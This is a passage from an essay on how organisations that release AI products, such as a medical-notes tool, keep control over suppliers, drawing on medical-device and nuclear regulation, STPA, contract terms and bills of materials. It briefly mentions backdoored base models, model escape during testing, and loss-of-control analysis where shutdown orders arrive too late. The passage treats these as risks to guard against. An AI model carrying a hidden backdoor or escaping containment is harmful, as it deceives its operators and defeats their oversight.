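Medical-device regulators work mainly through the manufacturer. In the United States, the manufacturer of a finished device must choose suppliers for their ability to meet its requirements, control them according to the risk, and check what they deliver. Since February 2026, the US rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will give notice of changes before making them. If the notes tool were a medical device, the medical firm would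 need to seek such an agreement from the AI company about updates to the base model.

The US medical device rules do not bind companies that make only components, though regulators encourage them to follow the same practices. Control over components therefore depends on the manufacturer's power over its suppliers. A large device maker can refuse to buy from a plastics firm that will not promise notice of changes, but a medical firm that buys from an AI company may have to accept that company's standard terms.

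In the EU, the organisations that certify medical devices must make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, and where appropriate to their suppliers. Lawmakers adopted this rule after a scandal in which the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German certifier failed to notice, partly because the company knew when inspectors were coming. A patient who sued the certifier argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the older rules did not generally oblige certifiers to examine such records or make surprise visits.

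The case concerns deception by a manufacturer, so we can learn little from it about honest misunderstandings further up a chain. But it suggests that an inspector should compare what a company says it used with what it bought. For an AI developer, an inspector could compare the data suppliers listed in its documentation with its invoices. This could reveal a labelling firm that the documentation omitted, but it would not reveal a wrong label.

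### Where should the duties fall?

If all the duties fall on the releasing organisation, the regulator has one company to question, and the company that knows how people use the product has to test it. This works well for a hazard like the warfarin error but badly for hazards hidden in the base model. It would also make hundreds of small firms investigate the same supplier.

A duty on the base model's maker avoids that repetition, because one correction or set of documents can serve every customer. There are also few such companies, so a regulator can supervise them closely, whereas it would soon run short of inspectors for a long list of small subcontractors. Cen and colleagues suggest that mapping the supply chain could show where intervention would be most effective. Private deals leave gaps in such a map, which a regulator could fill by requiring developers to keep registers like those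 the banks keep.

But the supplier cannot know every use, and heavy duties might make it refuse customers in sensitive fields. Schnurr warns that this could deprive fields such as medicine of useful AI. So the supplier and the releasing organisation need different duties. The AI company should disclose known faults, announce changes and cooperate with investigations, while the medical firm should decide what the tool must never do and test that it doesn't.

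The cost to small firms is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on individual negotiations. Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish general information, marked with the version it covers. This would help, because a small medical firm could read it without hiring a lawyer to request it. Revenue thresholds like California's also protect small companies, but they are a crude way to choose which suppliers to regulate, because a labelling firm with modest revenue may write thousands of the examples that shape a medical product.

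The exemption for volunteers who give software away is sensible, because they could not answer every user's compliance questions and might stop publishing if they had to. But a high-risk provider that uses a free library like LiteLLM, where the Mercor breach began, therefore has to do its own checks on the library.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could show sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted private assessor instead of to customers. Article 25 currently provides no separate legal basis for this, although contracts could provide for an assessor. The arrangement would protect the supplier's secrets while subjecting its claims to some scrutiny. But the medical firm might learn only that the assessor was satisfied, when it needs to know which errors to test for. The supplier should therefore have to disclose known faults to its customers, even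 if it keeps its training details private.

A regulator's power over foreign suppliers depends mainly on whether they want access to its market. The AI Act requires most model providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and a large company will usually comply to keep its European customers. A small labelling firm that never sells to Europe has no such reason to comply, so the practical course is to make the buyer responsible for knowing who did the work.

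Regulators can also turn to another company within reach, such as an app store, which is easier to find than the makers of every app. An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used a different law the same day to question Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users.

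The case for a new direct duty is strongest for firms that test the most capable models, because there are few of them and one mistake can affect several developers. A duty to contain the model and report any escape to a regulator would not interfere with how these firms choose tasks or score results. It would also override the confidentiality they owe their customers, so a regulator could learn the number of break-ins from the one company likely to know it.

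## What can a releasing organisation do to keep control, and does it work?

A company that gets most of its product from other organisations can have a legal duty to make it safe without having the means to do so. Several measures can help, but each restores only some of the four conditions for control (a goal, the power to act, observability and an adequate process model). Most of the evidence for these measures comes from nuclear plants and large software companies, so a buyer of AI components has to judge how well each one transfers.

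### In-house expertise

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lets nuclear site operators hire contractors for safety work, provided the operators remain *intelligent customers*. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to recognise when a job needs doing, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise the work, and judge the result before accepting it.

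The operator needs enough skill to judge a contractor's work, but not to do the work itself. If a contractor prepares the safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, the operator needs people who can check the contractor's method, data and assumptions and challenge its conclusions. They should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator.

ONR's inspectors ask how the operator arrived at its specification, why it chose the contractor and how it evaluated the finished work. The medical firm could ask itself the same questions. To justify an instruction to mark every drug, dose and allergy, it would have to explain what the labels were for, and a clinician taking part might well ask about drugs the doctor had stopped.

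Expertise mainly improves the firm's process model. It also makes feedback more useful, because someone has to recognise when a test result is worrying. The main cost is salaries, although the experts need not be permanent employees. ONR accepts *embedded contractors*, who work under the operator's own rules and training, so a small firm could contract a hospital pharmacist for two days a week. But ONR also expects a contingency plan wherever only one person holds the role, and a small firm may have only one person who understands both medicines and the tool.

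Expertise would help the medical firm judge the labels and the fine-tuning much more than the base model, which the AI company knows better. The designer of a new reactor also knows more about it than the operator does at first. ONR expects the operator to plan how it will take over that knowledge, and never to count the designer as part of its own core capability. The medical firm can avoid counting the AI company as part of its core capability, but the AI company is unlikely to teach a customer how its model works.

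ONR says decisions about contractors contributed directly to events during the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England. These cases are a good reason for customers to keep their own expertise, but they don't show how much doing so improves safety.

### Hazard analysis across company boundaries

Experts also need a method for finding hazards that no single supplier would notice. One is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas built on Leveson's theory. It has four steps:

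1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure. Each block can be a process, an instrument or a whole organisation, as *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains with the example of a municipality that uses an algorithm to decide who is eligible for welfare.
3. For each order in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or to stop it too soon.
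4. They work out how each unsafe order could come about, for instance because feedback is missing, and write requirements to prevent it.

A diagram of the medical-notes tool would have an arrow showing the labelling instructions that go from the seller to the main labelling firm. The analysts would ask when an instruction to mark every drug could be unsafe, such as when the doctor has just stopped the drug. Another arrow would show instructions passing from the main firm to the subcontractor, but no arrow would show the subcontractor's questions coming back. The seller could draw that part only if it knew about the subcontractor, but the exercise would at least make it ask who does the labelling.

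*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a Dutch program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It divides each system into stages along its supply chain, such as data collection, model development and use. Across the cases, teams in charge of different stages had no feedback between them. Developers of image generators, for example, often used datasets that another group had made earlier, with no way to send feedback to that group.

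Rismani and colleagues also added a type of scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. The paused warfarin that disappeared after an update would be an example.

The analyses took a lot of work. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists monthly for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose these systems partly because they could work closely with the teams building them, which a small customer of a large AI company cannot expect to do.

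Google has used STPA on some of its most complex systems. It reports that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work, and that together they revealed hundreds of scenarios that could cause an outage before any had done so. Its main example is a program that automatically reduces the computing allowance of services that don't use all of theirs. In 2021 the program received a false reading for a critical service and calculated an allowance far below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could intervene. But nobody had set up an alert about the pending cut, which went ahead and caused a significant outage.

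Google's experience is good evidence that a large company has the resources to use STPA and that the method directs attention to neglected feedback. Google does not say how many of the same problems its older methods would have found. It also controlled the systems it was analysing, so it could redesign them without asking a supplier.

For leading AI developers, the evidence is more preliminary. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic developer whose AI agents write code for its own systems. They reconstructed the developer's controls from safety frameworks, laws and other public documents. The documents named no person or team to carry out four kinds of duty, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a system. They gave someone authority to expand a deployment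 but nobody authority to reduce it. The STPA analysis showed how an order to shut down an agent could come too late because a warning sat in a queue or approval was slow.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have filled these gaps without publishing the details. They also defined the system as the developer alone, so they did not test the method on labellers, outside testers or customers.

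Many other studies leave out the stages before deployment, where companies outsource most. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, found that most of the studies it reviewed considered only how a system operates after deployment. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a programme manager warned that STPA would need "greater organization across teams and subject matter experts". Such coordination is difficult within one company and harder between companies that keep secrets from one another.

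STPA can therefore help a firm set the right safety constraints and correct its process model. It can also show which feedback is missing, but the firm still has to persuade a supplier to provide it.

### Fewer tiers and closer relationships

The inquiry into the AZF explosion wanted to ban multi-tier contracting at hazardous sites. ONR asks less of operators, who should consider the number of tiers when they award a contract, avoid unnecessarily long chains, and make sure each contractor understands their requirements. They should also seek assurance that subcontractors, not just the main contractor, understand how their work affects safety.

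The medical firm could adapt this by forbidding its labelling firm to subcontract without written approval and requiring every approved subcontractor to use the medical firm's original instructions. The medical firm would then know who was doing the work and could refuse a company it did not trust, which improves both observability and its power to act. However, the labelling firm could no longer call on whoever was available when it fell behind. The rule is also difficult to enforce, because a firm can pass on a digital file without anyone noticing. The rule does not shorten the chain behind the base model either.

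A buyer can also change its relationship with its existing suppliers. An ordinary contract tends to give each party a reason to hide mistakes, because admitting one may mean paying for it. Under a *relational contract*, the parties share some of the risks and rewards, exchange information openly and make important decisions together. In a chapter of the book by Hayes and Tillement, Gotcheva and colleagues explore whether such contracts could suit nuclear projects.

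In labelling, the seller might pay workers for time spent reporting doubtful cases, and share the cost of relabelling if its instructions were unclear. A worker who saw "stop the warfarin" would then lose no money by asking about it. ValuJet's contract gave SabreTech the opposite incentive by charging it a penalty for each day an aircraft was late.

A relational contract with the labelling firm would mainly bring better feedback, but the medical firm would have to commit to one labelling firm for longer and spend more time managing it. It would also still have to check the labels, because close relationships between buyers and contractors have had mixed results in other industries. A relational contract with the AI company is hardly realistic, because large providers give small customers standard terms.

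### Contract terms for AI

More conventional terms can also give the buyer information or a right to act. Four are particularly useful for AI.

An *audit right* lets the buyer see how a supplier works. For labelling, the buyer would want to read the instructions workers are using and ask several workers how they handle difficult cases. This takes time and travel, and an audit can easily miss the problem that matters. ValuJet, for example, had audited SabreTech in detail three months before the crash.

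*Notice of changes* gives the buyer time to compare a new version with the old one while both are available. The clause should cover changes to safeguards, standing instructions and hosting as well as new models. But Google's outage shows that a delay is useless if nobody is told about the change beforehand. The medical firm should decide in advance who will receive the notice, which tests that person will run, and who can postpone the update. The supplier may still refuse to promise much notice, or to keep the old version available long enough to compare the two.

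*Incident reporting* obliges a supplier to tell the buyer about break-ins and serious faults, but only those it has discovered. The hosting providers in Moore's experiment would have had nothing to report, because they did not know that their systems had been broken into. Buyers therefore need to ask what a supplier monitors as well as how soon it must report a problem.

The last term concerns testers. A security commentary in SC Media points out that most incident clauses cover only the customer's own test, so a tester that finds a fault while working for someone else may have no duty to tell the customer. The commentary proposes three remedies:

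- **A record of every run:** it would include the version of the test software, the network access that was really in force, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards.
- **Notice of shared faults:** the tester would have to warn a customer about a serious fault in any configuration or service its tests had used, whoever discovered the fault.
- **A right to have old runs checked:** the customer could ask the tester to work out which past runs the fault had affected.

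The other two terms are practical only if the tester keeps run records. Otherwise, it may find that it has deleted its logs, or that somebody changed a setting without recording which tests used it. A contractual promise of an isolated network can't replace these records, because the customer needs them when that promise turns out to be false.

After a fault, these terms would make it easier to see what happened, at a modest cost if software keeps the records automatically. They would not have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests, because neither Irregular nor its customers knew that the connection was open. Irregular also warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. The terms might have mattered more for smaller customers, which have less influence over a tester. SC Media's commentary proposes the terms but gives no evidence from contracts that already include them.

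### Lists of components and signed models

When a food company finds a contaminated ingredient, it can use batch numbers to trace the affected products and tell the supplier, which can then warn its other customers. Sheh and Geappen use this comparison to explain why AI systems need similar records. An *AI bill of materials* lists a system's datasets, models, software and other components, with their sources. If the medical firm discovered that some labels followed a faulty translation of its instructions, it could use such a list to find which versions of the tool it had trained on those labels.

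SPDX and CycloneDX, which began as formats for listing software components, now have fields for a model's training data, origin, licence and integrity. Model cards cover more about how well a model performs and what it is for, which the other two formats do not focus on. Sheh and Geappen compare model cards to the nutrition label on food rather than its list of ingredients. The British project TAIBOM aims to cover the whole supply chain, but when Sheh and Geappen described it in 2025, it still covered only a single neural network.

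An AI bill of materials also depends on suppliers' records, which are often poor. The missing dataset licences and the errors in banks' supplier registers are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that many AI bills of materials will also contain gaps and mistakes.

*Signed models* address the narrower problem of someone altering a model on its way to the buyer. The publisher uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to the model's file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. The check takes little effort, but it does not protect the buyer if an attacker steals the secret key or alters the model before the publisher signs it. A customer that only sends requests to a hosted model never receives the file, so it cannot itself check the signature.

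Even a complete and accurate list of components would not show how a system behaves. For the medical tool, it would name the base model, the hospital recordings, the labels and both labelling firms. A reader could confirm every entry without learning that the tool lists discontinued drugs as current, because that behaviour came from how training combined the components. Sheh and Geappen note that risks from different suppliers can interact in an AI system in ways that are hard to deduce. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoor is an extreme case, since every entry would be correct even though the model contained a backdoor.

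A bill of materials therefore restores one part of observability by showing where each component came from. This helps a firm act quickly once it knows about a fault, but the firm has to find the fault some other way.

### Acceptance tests and second suppliers

A buyer can find some faults by testing, which usually requires less cooperation from suppliers than an audit does. How much a test reveals depends on what the buyer has decided the system must do. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR, reports that the expected behaviour of AI applications is often poorly specified and that their decision-making is opaque, which limits what testing can achieve. Adelard recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system before looking at the AI component. Under that approach, the medical firm would write its acceptance test after the STPA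 exercise and include cases where a doctor stops, pauses or replaces a drug.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who reads an AI agent's explanation before its code will tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They derived this from their model of the review process and did not test it on reviewers, but guarding against it is easy. Clinicians testing a tool that lists medicines from a recording should write their own list before they see the tool's. This takes longer than correcting the tool's list, so it makes the test more expensive.

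A buyer with a second supplier has more power to act because it can leave the first. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear operators that depend on a single specialised contractor to justify relying on one and explain what they would do if the contract ended. An AI buyer that wants a real alternative has to fine-tune and test a second model in advance, and repeat the tests when either model changes.

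Running both models can also reveal mistakes. Suppose each one wrongly drops a paused drug from 1% of notes. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only one note in 10,000, and a clinician can review the roughly 2% of notes on which they disagree. But if half of each model's errors come from labels that both were trained on, both will be wrong on about one note in 200, and comparing their outputs won't reveal those mistakes. Two suppliers therefore provide less protection when they share data, environments or a host.

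### Bringing work in-house

The most drastic remedy is to stop outsourcing. A firm that does its own labelling can read the instructions, question the workers and correct the labels the same day, which improves both observability and its power to act. But it still has to write good instructions, and problems can still arise in-house. Google's outage happened inside a single company, and the missing duties that Carlucci and colleagues found were also inside a developer.

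The firm also has to give someone responsibility for the hazards it has taken back. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, argues in his foreword to the book by Hayes and Tillement that decentralised responsibility for catastrophic risk contributes to major accidents. The clinicians, engineers and product managers at the medical firm could each assume that another group was checking for discontinued drugs, much as separate companies might.

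Bringing work in-house also has disadvantages. The firm loses specialists it could not employ full time and outsiders who might question its assumptions. It also loses what a supplier learns from other customers. For example, OpenAI heard about the fault in Irregular's test environment because Anthropic used the same tester. A small firm that trained its own base model would probably be replacing a good model with a much worse one.

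ONR expects operators to have a *make-or-buy policy*, which sets out why they keep some work and contract out the rest. The policy should consider both short- and long-term safety, and commercial reasons may influence the choice but not override safety. An AI buyer with such a policy could decide task by task. The medical firm could have its own clinicians write the labelling instructions and label a few hundred reference transcripts, then pay others to label the remaining thousands. This would cost much less than doing all the labelling itself, and the firm would still make the decisions that depend most on knowing how doctors use the notes.

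### A small set of measures for the medical firm

Suppose the medical firm can afford a part-time clinician, an engineer and a few weeks of hazard analysis, but not every measure in this section. The selection below prioritises hazards that could injure a patient and measures the firm can carry out mostly by itself.

| Measure | Hazard it addresses | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clinician and an engineer who specify and judge suppliers' work, each with a trained deputy | Work that meets the contract but is unsafe in use | Neither can examine the base model |
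| A short STPA exercise that includes the contractor and the labelling firm, followed by tests of the complete tool | Discontinued drugs on the current list | Nobody thinks of a hazard |
| Approval of subcontractors, one set of labelling instructions and a direct channel for questions | An upset stomach recorded as an allergy | A labeller secretly uses a chatbot or passes the work on |
| A dated model version, notice of changes and a comparison of old and new versions | Paused warfarin missing after an update | The supplier changes something without notice |
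| Weekly checks of notes against recordings, and the power to switch off the medicines list | Errors that first appear in real use | The error is too rare for the sample |

The first three measures would give the firm a good chance of catching the original warfarin error before release. The comparison could catch the later error. Weekly checks guard against mistakes in the firm's own analysis, but they require the hospitals' permission to keep recordings temporarily and review them.

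I would leave out a second base model, because if the AI company withdrew its service, doctors could go back to writing notes themselves, which would be slow but probably safe. There would be no such fallback for a tool that hospitals could not easily do without. A simple register of suppliers and versions would be enough at first, because a detailed bill of materials would take more effort and still not show what the tool does with a paused drug.

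Rare errors would remain. If a tool writes 5,000 notes a week and makes a dangerous mistake in one note per 1,000, clinicians who check 100 notes a week will see the first mistake after about ten weeks on average. By then the tool will have made about 50. Doctors may correct some of them, but others will stay in patients' records until someone searches for them.

The firm would also have no reliable protection against a hidden trigger in the base model, or against a host that secretly copies consultations. It could remove patients' names before sending the recordings for processing, but the details of an unusual illness might still identify someone.

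These measures could weaken over time. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a series of reasonable adjustments can relax several controls at once, because the same pressure to save time acts on all of them. After six months without a serious error, the medical firm might check 20 notes a week instead of 100, approve a subcontractor without a visit and leave a deputy's post vacant. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly report figures such as monitoring coverage and the time between a warning and a response. The medical firm could similarly show its directors how many notes clinicians checked each month and how long corrections took.

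If the remaining risk is too high, the firm can remove the medicines list and sell a tool that only transcribes. Doctors would have to enter the medicines themselves, and the tool would be worth less to them. But the firm would not need any supplier's permission to make the change.
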